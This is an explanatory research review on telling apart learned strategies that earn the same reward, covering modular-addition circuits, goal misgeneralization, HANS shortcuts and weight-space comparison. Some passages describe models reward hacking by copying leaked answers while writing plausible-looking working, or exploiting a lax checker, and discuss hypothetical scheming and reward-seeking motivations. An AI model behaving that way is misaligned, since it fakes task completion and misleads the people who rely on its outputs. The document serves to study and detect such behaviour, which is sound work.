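# Detecting different learned strategies behind the same reward in fine-tuned models

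## What it means to earn the same reward by different strategies

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained neural network, usually to make it better at one kind of task. One common form is reinforcement learning from a checked outcome. A language model writes an answer, a program checks the result and gives it a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-reward answers more likely. Because the reward depends only on the result, two models can earn the same reward by quite different strategies. To find out whether they have, researchers compare the models' behaviour, weights and activations (the numbers each network computes as it processes text), and run experiments that alter those activations.

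In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a language model with about three billion weights on ordinary maths problems, and another on problems preceded by the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. A response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer passed the check and 0 if it did not. The first model learned to solve the problems, while the second learned to copy the ID but still wrote out working that looked like a solution. Solved and copied answers that pass the check receive the same reward, so the reward cannot be used to distinguish them. However, the copying model fails when the ID contains a wrong number.

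A strategy here is the way a model gets from input to rewarded output. We can identify it by what the model relies on and how the model would act if that changed. One of the two maths models relies on the text of the problem, and the other relies on the ID. The second model is also reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. The flaw can be in the input, as with the leaked answer, or in the checker. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let the checker accept any negative number as correct, and models learned to put a minus sign in front of their answers.

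### What the reward leaves open

A little notation makes the problem exact. A policy is a rule that gives, for each input, the probability of each possible output; a language model with fixed weights is one. Call the training distribution D: the kinds of input on which the model trains and earns reward. If r(x, y) is the reward for output y on input x, the expected reward of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π given x.

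Let J* be the best value that any policy within reach of the training can achieve, and ε a small margin. The near-optimal set is then

Π(ε) = { π : J* − J(π) ≤ ε }.

*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) defines the set this way for reinforcement learning, and restricts it to whatever class of policies an auditor cares about, such as those one training pipeline can produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) had already described the counterpart for models that predict labels, calling a pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors with about the same error on new data from the training distribution.

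If two policies both reach J*, the reward term of the training objective has the same value for both, and more data from D will not change that. If their values of J differ by less than ε, the noise of a finite run may well swamp the difference. J does not depend on how an output was produced or on what the policy does with inputs outside D. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures something similar about reasoning models: when reward means a matching final answer, guessing and then verifying the guess always beats giving up, and the objective does not distinguish an answer the model derived from one it searched for. The paper names a controlled training experiment as the natural next step. Multiple-choice tasks make it even easier to earn reward without deriving the answer, since, as *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) points out, a model can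 guess from a small set of possible answers.

Sometimes a model learns a bad strategy because it scores better than a sound one, a problem that resembles underspecification but has a different cause. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the rest of the image lacked, so the best score required using it, and every training run should show the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, a sound strategy scores as well as the unsound one, and which one the model learns is arbitrary.

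Repeating the training can tell these apart. A run is one complete training of a model from a given starting point, and a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data and the initial values of any new weights. Researchers can train several models with runs that differ only in seed, then test them on inputs outside D. If performance drops similarly in all of them, the training data probably rewarded the wrong thing. If their results vary widely, the pipeline was underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found this variation in every application they tried, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

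By this standard, the leaked-answer case is a tie only between individual responses. Wang and colleagues counted a model as hacking only once its average reward exceeded that of the model trained without the leak, so copying earned more reward overall.

### The agent that ran right

The best-known example of a real tie between strategies comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. An agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave agents a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, they always put the coin at the far right end, against a wall, so getting the coin and running to the right earned exactly the same reward. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the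 enemies competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the skills carry over to the new situation without the goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct throughout and the agents score badly on it in the new levels.

Two later replications support this finding. The agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also headed for the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle. In *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a scripted agent that just cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the gap. In the original experiments, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy for which the coin was invisible, so "ignores the coin" may be slightly too strong.

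Langosco and colleagues found that the agents did far better at going for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, even though the choice of strategy could have affected no more than 2% of the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Either change adds inputs to D on which the two strategies earn different rewards, so running right is no longer among the best policies.

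### What settles the choice

When several strategies earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which one the model learns. One factor is the starting model. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that the model actually produces, so from the beginning it can reinforce a strategy the model already uses occasionally, but not one the model never tries, however good that strategy would have been. Many fine-tuning recipes also add a penalty, separate from the reward, for moving away from the starting model, which favours the strategy closest to it. These effects follow from how the algorithms work, but how much they matter in a given case has to be measured.

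Some strategies are also easier to learn than others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when it rests on simpler features than the intended one, or when it is met more often along the way. They tested the first idea in a maze, where an agent earned reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. Colour and shape predicted the reward equally well, and the line's position was random. When they then offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not rewarded colour over shape, so the preference came from the network and the way it learns. They tested the second idea in a game where the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. After training where chests were plentiful, the agent was tested where keys were plentiful. It went out of its way to gather every key, even though half of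 them were useless.

D'Amour and colleagues show that changing only the random seed can change which shortcut a model learns. The coin agents, by contrast, behaved consistently across seeds, even though the training reward did not favour running right over getting the coin. When several runs behave alike, the reward may have determined the strategy, or the runs may share a bias.

### Three levels of difference

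Two models can differ in at least three ways: in their outputs on the training inputs, in their behaviour on other inputs, or in their internal computation. Models can match in one of these ways and differ in another more easily than one might expect.

Policies that earn equal reward can produce different outputs even during training. Shihab and colleagues construct an extreme case in which an entrance leads at random into one of M corridors, and policy number i does something unusual only in corridor i. Every action everywhere earns the full reward, so all M policies are optimal. An auditor who checks n places can name the right policy with a probability of at most (n + 1)/M, which is about one in ten for 1,000 corridors and 100 checks. A rare difference in behaviour can therefore go undetected for a long time despite a perfect score. Shihab and colleagues built the example to be hard, and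 they stress that a large number of near-optimal policies does not by itself make auditing difficult, since auditing is easy when each check reveals a lot.

Different outputs may be only weak evidence of different strategies. A language model run twice on the same problem will often word its solution differently, even though its weights are the same and its method quite possibly is too.

In the opposite case, networks behave identically but differ internally. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 small networks, differing only in random seed, to drive a simulated taxi. (The Rashomon effect is the statisticians' name for many models fitting the same data equally well.) They used a formal verification tool to work out every situation each network could reach and every move it would make there. Eighty-two networks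 were certain to complete five jobs and behaved identically, but they differed in how the input features ranked by their effect on each network's choices. In the printed results, the same feature ranks first for every network, but fuel ranks second for some and the taxi's position ranks second for others.

Five networks that had behaved identically on a task with five jobs then behaved differently on a longer one with seven. One still always finished, one finished 94% of the time, one finished about 18% of the time, and two never finished. The networks learned by imitating an optimal driver rather than from reward, which limits the parallel with reinforcement learning. It is also unclear whether the feature rankings explain which networks failed.

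Gross and colleagues also warn that two policies may look the same under one measure and different under another, which applies to all work on the inside of networks. These measures usually use activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations, such as whether a maths model is using the leaked ID.

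Such a tool may detect something that doesn't drive behaviour. The coin agents, for example, had a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead and an actor that picked the moves. The critic gave its highest values when the agent stood at the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on those values, which would suggest that the agent's goal was the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

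### Motivations that earn the same reward

The same question arises about the motivations of more capable systems. In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a framework for it called the behavioral selection model. *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, restates the model and builds on it. The model treats training as a selection process. A motivation leads to actions, which have consequences such as reward. Reward leads the training algorithm to strengthen the motivation, which then has more influence on what the AI does in deployment. With these links drawn as a causal graph, one can ask which motivations secure their own influence through the actions they cause.

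Three families of motivations earn the same reward about equally well. Fitness-seekers want influence itself, or something just before it in the causal chain, such as reward. This family includes reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Schemers want something that influence would later make possible, and pursue reward as a means to it. Kludges are bundles of narrower motivations that together happen to produce the rewarded behaviour. One component might be a habit of hard-coding the expected answer when a test case is faulty.

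Within the first family the tie can be exact. In reinforcement learning the quantity that strengthens the action at step t is its return,

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …,

where γ is a discount on later rewards. Language models usually get a single reward at the end. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return of every action then equals the reward for the whole episode, and an AI that wants only return on its current action behaves exactly like one that wants reward for the episode. Hand out rewards at several steps and the two may part ways.

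Since all these motivations produce about the same behaviour in training, Redwood Research leaves the choice between them to the tie-breakers described above, which it calls implicit priors. A schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning (pursue reward because it serves the long-term goal, and stop when it doesn't), and the part about stopping is never used during training, so it might disappear. The labels also describe behaviour without specifying a mechanism, so an AI counts as seeking return if it behaves as though it wanted return, even if it never reasons about return. Redwood's framework is therefore useful for listing possible motivations and predicting what they would lead an AI to do elsewhere, but much less useful for deciding what to look for inside a network. Measuring reward-seeking in an actual model takes experiments that change what the model believes about its grader.

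A list of families also doesn't show how likely each one is, and counting the possible solutions in each is not a reliable way to find out. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming lays out one such counting argument. A great many long-term goals would lead a schemer to earn high reward, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do the same, so training should tend to produce schemers. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope in February 2024, applies the same logic to a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. Far more functions fit those examples and fail elsewhere than add correctly, so by this logic the network should never learn to add, yet networks do generalize. Researchers who deliberately trained for bad solutions found networks with near-perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new data,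 often with weights quite close to those of good solutions, but ordinary training doesn't end up at them.

In the replies to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* on the Alignment Forum, critics objected that Carlsmith says a bare count is not enough without reasoning about what neural networks tend to learn, and that serious versions of the argument weight goals by their complexity instead of treating them as equally likely. That seems right, but it concedes the main point, because the conclusion then depends on the weighting rather than the count. A later forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, makes the same point with an old puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one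 picks a random midpoint, so "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The post still accepts counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how training proceeds.

The size of the near-optimal set does not show which member training will produce, but the set still exists. Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that a precise inner goal exists at all. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at small black dots, which are nearly always flies, and they think there may be no fact about whether it is aiming at dots or at flies. Even if they are right, one can show the frog a dot that is not a fly, just as one can move the coin, and a strategy can be defined by what happens then without assuming an inner goal.

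One can partly measure the missing prior by training several runs from the same starting point and seeing which strategies they learn. This first requires deciding what counts as a different strategy and building test inputs on which the rival strategies give different answers. Behaviour and weights are the simplest to compare across runs, so they come first. Activations come next, and can be used to group whole runs or the individual answers of a single model that may be mixing strategies. Features that a second network learns from the activations can help describe the difference in words, and those descriptions then need testing.

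A grouping method will usually return groups even when no real ones exist, so each step needs controls. Experiments on people and animals who reach the same score by different routes can supply designs for these controls. Neurofeedback experiments can too. In these, a learner sees a score computed from its own internal activity and has to change that score, and researchers have now tried this with language models. The last step is to confirm the strategy by changing what the model supposedly relies on, either in the input or inside the network, and checking whether the answer changes as it should if the model uses that strategy.

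## Decide what would count as a different strategy

Two training runs almost never end with the same weights, so every run has its own strategy if any internal difference counts, while all successful runs share one if only the score counts. Researchers have to pick a level of description between these extremes, and that choice alone can determine whether two runs count as using different strategies.

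The best-studied dispute about what counts as a different strategy concerns very small networks that learn to add whole numbers modulo a prime p, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by p. With p = 59, for instance, 40 + 30 gives 11. The networks learn from examples with correct answers rather than from reward, but they suit the question well. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, and the networks in dispute get all of them right, so their answers cannot reveal a difference. Whether their strategies count as different therefore depends on how one describes their internal computation.

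### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. One had ordinary trainable attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. The other had its attention fixed so that both input numbers always contributed equally. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already reverse-engineered the trainable version and concluded that it worked like a clock face. Zhong and colleagues argued that the fixed version used a different algorithm, which they called the pizza.

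Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The network represents each number by a list of values called an embedding, and training arranges these embeddings in a circle. The number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p is the angle from each number to the next and k is a whole number called the frequency.

The clock adds the two angles. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points, using identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and arrives at the point with angle w(a+b). It then compares that point with the point for every candidate answer c. The output score of c is

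clock: cos(w(a+b−c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

The pizza takes the midpoint of the two points instead. By another standard identity, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The part in the large bracket fixes a line through the centre of the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line. Each possible answer therefore owns two thin opposite slices of the disc, hence the name. The network still has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on, and to double the angle from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b). Absolute values do both jobs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. They are also easy to build from the standard units of these networks, called ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and block negative ones. The resulting score is

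pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The correct answer still scores highest, but the extra factor shrinks every score when a and b are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. For p = 59 and k = 1, the factor is 1 when a − b = 0, and the correct answer scores only about 0.006 higher than its nearest neighbour. When a − b = 29, the factor is about 0.03 and the lead falls to about 0.00015, which a slight inaccuracy anywhere in the network could eliminate.

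Adding a circle with k = 2 solves that problem, because its factor at a − b = 29 is almost 1. The k = 2 circle is weak at a − b = 15, where the k = 1 circle still has a factor of 0.70. So a pizza network needs several frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of their fixed-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the trainable-attention network's was still 100%.

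### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues turned the two formulas into two measurements. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The two numbers contribute equally to an average, so a pizza network should be near 100%. In a multiplication, the effect of changing one number depends on the other, so a clock network should be lower. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the network with fixed attention and 33.36% for the one with trainable attention.

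Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b. It is the average spread of scores within these groups divided by the spread over all pairs. It is near 0 if the scores depend mostly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. The values were 0.17 for fixed attention and 0.85 for trainable attention. A further check on the fixed-attention network isolated one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

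Zhong and colleagues also found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock when they varied how much of the trained attention the network kept. But this sorting only covers networks whose embeddings form circles, which were about 34% of their one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. They left the others, some with embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, for later study. The cutoff was also somewhat loose. They give 0.4 as the typical boundary for distance irrelevance but used 0.6 to separate the two phases.

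Even at this stage, Zhong and colleagues defined "pizza" fairly abstractly, by the extra factor in the output rather than by the circuit that produces it. They did so because any symmetric sum of the two numbers' circle coordinates contains that factor.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how fixed-attention networks double the angle. A unit tuned to an input angle φ most strongly affects answers at angle 2φ, and the units' angles are spread around the circle. The sum of their contributions approximates an integral, with each unit supplying one rectangle under a curve. The researchers found the same pattern in most of the 151 networks they trained.

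Surprisingly, the clock formula fitted the output of their main network better than the pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variance a formula explains) of 0.98 against 0.86. When they kept only the contribution that passes through absolute values, the order reversed, with 0.99 for the pizza and 0.85 for the clock. The units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which raises the correct answer's score where the pizza factor is close to zero. This corrects the pizza's failures and makes the total output look like a clock's, so sorting the network by that output would have misclassified it as a clock even though its main mechanism is a pizza.

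### The claim of one abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both kinds of network carry out the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem breaks one remainder problem into smaller ones. Suppose an unknown number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both. This works because 91 = 7 × 13. The theorem doesn't help with a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors to use.

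McCracken and colleagues therefore use looser lists, which they call approximate cosets, made up of numbers that are close together on a circle. On the circle with frequency 17, one of the three main frequencies in Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention network, adding 7 moves a number only 1/59 of the way round, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. So numbers such as 0, 7, 14 and 52 are close together, and a unit that responds strongly to one also responds to the others. Each frequency gives a different approximate coset containing the correct answer, and the network outputs the answer with the most support across all the frequencies.

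The evidence comes from McCracken and colleagues, who fitted simple waves to individual units. A wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency described the input to the great majority of first-layer units well. Replacing units with their fitted waves preserved the network's accuracy, although deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies should grow roughly as log n for a modulus n, and it did so in clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention.

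The pizza and the clock are still different circuits. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different pizza or clock circuits could compute the same features. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. Their disagreement with Zhong and colleagues is partly about the word "algorithm", which Zhong and colleagues used for the steps inside one frequency and McCracken and colleagues use for how the whole network combines its frequencies.

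Other general descriptions also group the networks together. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a two-layer network's solution as a majority vote among frequencies. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) treats circular embeddings as the regularity that recurs across studies, and clock and pizza both have these embeddings by definition.

McCracken and colleagues revisit the disagreement using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the hardware carries that out. They place their own algorithm at the level of the problem, where one would expect only modular addition itself. Marr's levels are a useful reminder to say what one is comparing, but people can evidently disagree about which level a description belongs to.

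### Whether the clock exists at all

Largely the same team goes further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), arguing that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

They downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and looked at the inputs to the units just after the attention step. If the clock network added angles there, the 3,481 pairs should form a circle. If it averaged points, they should fill a disc. Both networks showed the same disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. In both, the units also responded less as a and b moved apart, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as evidence of a pizza network.

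To check that this was not a quirk of two networks, they trained hundreds more and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each unit most. A unit that treats the two numbers alike peaks where a = b. The distributions of these peaks under fixed and trainable attention were nearly the same, about 0.03 apart. Each was 0.17 to 0.20 away from the distribution for a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

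They also compared topology using Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a shape. Across 100 seeds per model type, both attention versions mostly formed discs in the first layer, while the side-by-side network formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

The mathematical argument against the clock is weaker than it may sound, because its main theorem assumes that the input to every first-layer unit is one wave in a plus one wave in b. A clock needs products of the two, so the assumption excludes it from the start. The argument therefore depends on how well these sums fit real units, and they fit most of them very well. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report in an appendix that under trainable attention some units also have a term that depends on a + b, which is what multiplication would produce. They describe attention there as a weak form of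 nonlinearity.

Together, the replies seem to refute the idea that fixed and trainable attention lead to two algorithms with nothing in common. They also make it hard to treat dependence on a − b as unique to one of them. Zhong and colleagues' result is no longer a convincing counterexample to universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still found differences between the two attention versions when they recalculated gradient symmetricity over every combination of a, b and c. Individual networks from the two versions overlapped, but the groups were clearly apart. The distance between the groups was 0.78, compared with 1.24 and 1.35 between each group and the side-by-side network. In the appendix, they call this a very strong difference but then conclude that the two versions are very close under all metrics,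 which is hard to reconcile. The two versions also had different learning rates and different penalties on large weights, so attention may not be the only cause of the difference. These results suggest that networks differ by degree in how similarly their units treat a and b.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues even count the side-by-side network as a variant of the same solution, because a linear projection flattens its torus into the disc. Someone who did not allow that flattening would count two solutions.

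If a strategy is what a model relies on and how it would act if that changed, then the clock and pizza networks share a strategy with respect to their inputs. Both use a and b, and no possible sum distinguishes them, but damaging their internals does. When only one circle was left, Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention network failed at particular values of a − b, while the accuracy of the network with trainable attention did not depend on a − b.

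### Writing down the rivals first

Before looking inside a model, it helps to write down the rival strategies, the level at which they differ, and one observation that would distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues had most of these, since their two formulas make opposite predictions about a − b. But a network that mixes the two gives an intermediate result, and the shifting cutoff shows why one should also decide in advance what such a result will mean.

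The level matters because it determines which observations can tell strategies apart. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, works out which month comes six months after August. The model reuses the compact circuitry with which it does ordinary addition, rather than its dedicated representations of months, as researchers had expected. Both methods give February, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. It would be more useful to disable the addition circuitry and see whether the model still gets months right. The difference also matters in practice, because a general addition circuit gives some reason to expect correct answers on unfamiliar kinds of addition.

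The two maths models that Wang and colleagues trained are an easier case. The solver works out the answer from the problem, while the answer-reader copies it from the problem ID. Because they rely on different parts of the input, a behavioural test is enough to distinguish them. If both models are given a problem whose answer is 12 but whose ID contains 15, the solver should answer 12 and the answer-reader 15.

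Removing the ID would be a poorer test than supplying a wrong one, because a model that can solve the problem without an ID might still copy whenever one is available. The test problems should also range from easy to hard, since a model could solve the easy ones and copy the rest. In that case, the evaluator has to determine which strategy produced each answer. If the model answers 9, neither description fits, and someone needs to think of a third.

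Writing down the level also shows which differences to ignore. One model might solve a problem with algebra while another tries small numbers until one fits. If the question is whether a model reads the leaked answer, both count as solvers, even if their activations have a low similarity score. If the solving method matters, it needs its own pair of candidate strategies and its own test, such as problems whose solutions are too large or awkward to find by trying numbers. One could also count two models as the same when they ignore the same changes to the input, a definition that suits comparisons between many runs.

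When nobody can name an observation that would distinguish two proposed strategies, they may be two descriptions of the same strategy. This is quite possibly true of the majority vote and the approximate remainder theorem.

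## Train several runs and compare their behaviour and weights

Once the rival strategies are written down, the next step is to see which of them training produces. This takes more than one run, because if one maths model copies the leaked answer, its training pipeline might produce copiers every time or only one time in twenty.

### How many runs, and what to vary

The number of runs depends on how rare a strategy one is willing to miss. If a strategy appears in a share q of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that none of n runs uses it is

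(1 − q)^n.

For q = 0.2, the chance that every run misses the strategy is 5.5% after 13 runs and 4.4% after 14. For q = 0.1, it takes 29 runs to get below 5%. By the same formula, a few matching runs are only weak evidence that no other strategy is likely. If five runs all use one strategy, another strategy that appears in 45% of runs would still have had about a 5% chance of not appearing. For the same 5% chance, that share falls to 26% after ten matching runs and 3% after 100.

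A single odd run may have gone wrong, so it is better to see a strategy in at least two runs. For q = 0.1, a team needs 46 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice. That many runs is practical for small models and short fine-tunes but rarely for large ones. A team that can train only five runs should claim only to have looked for common strategies.

To estimate q, researchers should change only the seed between runs and keep the starting model, data, reward, learning rate, number of steps and stopping rule the same. In reinforcement learning, the seed determines the data order, any new weights and which answers the model samples. Varying the learning rate as well may uncover more strategies, but the share of runs that learn each strategy then describes a mix of training setups. To find out which source of randomness matters more, researchers can vary each one independently, for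 example by training every combination of five sets of initial weights and five data orders.

Runs that differ only in seed will get slightly different scores, and much of that difference can be noise from the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measures this noise across 1,000 runs each of two sizes of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. With unlimited test examples, these figures would have been an estimated 0.21 and 2.08. So nearly all the variation in the smaller model came from the particular test examples, while most of the variation in the larger model reflected real differences between runs. For the smaller model, the 15% of runs that did best on one set of held-out examples beat the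 average by only 0.09 points on another.

### Inputs on which the rivals disagree

Researchers distinguish runs with equal scores by using a diagnostic set, a collection of test inputs on which rival strategies give different answers, such as the maths problems with a wrong ID. A much-studied diagnostic set comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me", a pair from MNLI, a large training collection for this task.

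A model can do well on MNLI partly by using the overlap between the two sentences. HANS, a diagnostic set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, tests for three shortcuts of this kind.

| Shortcut | What it accepts | A mistake it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made from the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor" |
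| Subsequence | Any unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase in the premise's grammar | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept" |

For each shortcut, HANS also contains sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. These matter because a model that rejects every hypothesis would get all the misleading pairs right without understanding grammar. A model that uses a shortcut should accept both kinds of pair, while one that follows the grammar should accept only pairs whose hypothesis follows from the premise.

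In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. On fresh MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Two models that are right 84% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on only about 72%, so these runs shared most of their errors.

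The runs' accuracy varied widely on HANS, where guessing would give 50%. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. When the premise contained a prepositional phrase, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

Most of the variation was in one of the six categories of HANS examples, the one where shared words are misleading. Average accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%, but no run got more than 4% of the category's passive sentences right. Such sentences can show that a recipe teaches a bad shortcut, but they can't distinguish one run from another, so a diagnostic set for comparing runs needs enough items of medium difficulty. With only 100 items, a score near 50% has a standard error of five points, and two runs at 45% and 55% could easily be equally good.

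Scores in this category averaged 28% with a standard deviation of 12 points, so the runs did not cluster at the two extremes. The share of runs that "use word overlap" therefore depends on the cutoff score, and the formula for the chance of missing a strategy can be applied only after a cutoff is chosen.

### The loss between two models

A diagnostic set reveals only the differences that somebody thought to test for. Comparing weights doesn't require a list of rivals. If A and B are the weights of two runs, one can mix them number by number,

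W(α) = αA + (1 − α)B,

and let α go from 0 to 1. Each mixture is a network, and together they form a straight line from B to A. Researchers then measure the loss of these networks. Loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, written L here.

If the loss along the line stays about as low as at its ends, the two models are linearly connected. If it rises in the middle, there is a barrier between them. The barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds what one would expect from drawing a straight line between the two end values:

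BH(A, B) = max over α of [ L(W(α)) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B) ].

This can miss a ridge when the ends themselves have high loss. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, therefore introduced the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any piece of the line:

CG(A, B) = max of BH(P, Q), over all points P and Q on the line from A to B.

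Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.40, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.40. A straight line between the two end losses stays at 0.40, and the loss never exceeds it, so the barrier height is 0. This measure misses the ridge between the two dips because the losses at the ends are higher than the ridge. A straight line between the second and fourth losses stays at 0.10, and the loss at the middle point is 0.20, so the convexity gap is 0.10.

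Juneja and colleagues applied this to the 100 MNLI models that McCoy and colleagues had published. For each pair, they measured the loss at steps of one tenth along the line, on a random sample of 512 ordinary MNLI examples. Halving the sample left the groups unchanged. A full comparison of 100 models took 114 hours on a graphics processor, while training 100 models on a different task took about 500 hours.

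### Two groups of BERT models

Juneja and colleagues used spectral clustering to split their models into two groups based on the table of gaps. The method treats each model as a point in a network and links models more strongly when the gap between them is smaller. It then uses the main patterns of these links, which are eigenvectors of a matrix built from them, to give each model a few coordinates that place strongly linked models close together. A grouping method such as k-means, which divides points around a chosen number of averages, can then split the models into groups.

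The group of 88 models averaged 30.1% accuracy on the misleading word-overlap examples, and the group of 12 averaged 9.6%, so both did worse than guessing. The larger group also tends to wrongly accept a hypothesis that is a complete phrase of the premise, an error that requires some grasp of grammar. Juneja and colleagues describe the larger group as aware of syntax and the smaller one as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compares the activations of the same 100 models.

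Juneja and colleagues also found groups of models on QQP, in which a model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and on CoLA, in which it judges whether a sentence is grammatical. On CoLA, one of the 48 models stood apart from the rest, and it did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

Strategies with shares this small are easy to miss. Someone who trained ten MNLI models would have a 28% chance of seeing no bag-of-words model, and would need 24 runs to get that chance below 5%. If the lone CoLA model represents a strategy that appears in one run out of 48, getting the chance of missing it below 5% would take 143 runs.

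The groups also differed in ordinary performance, so they are not a clean case of equal scores. Average MNLI accuracy was 84.4% in the larger group and 83.9% in the smaller, a large difference compared with the variation within each group. Measured in the larger group's standard deviations, the averages were 2.5 apart on MNLI but only 1.9 apart on the word-overlap test. On QQP, they were 7.0 apart on the ordinary score and 2.4 apart on the diagnostic set.

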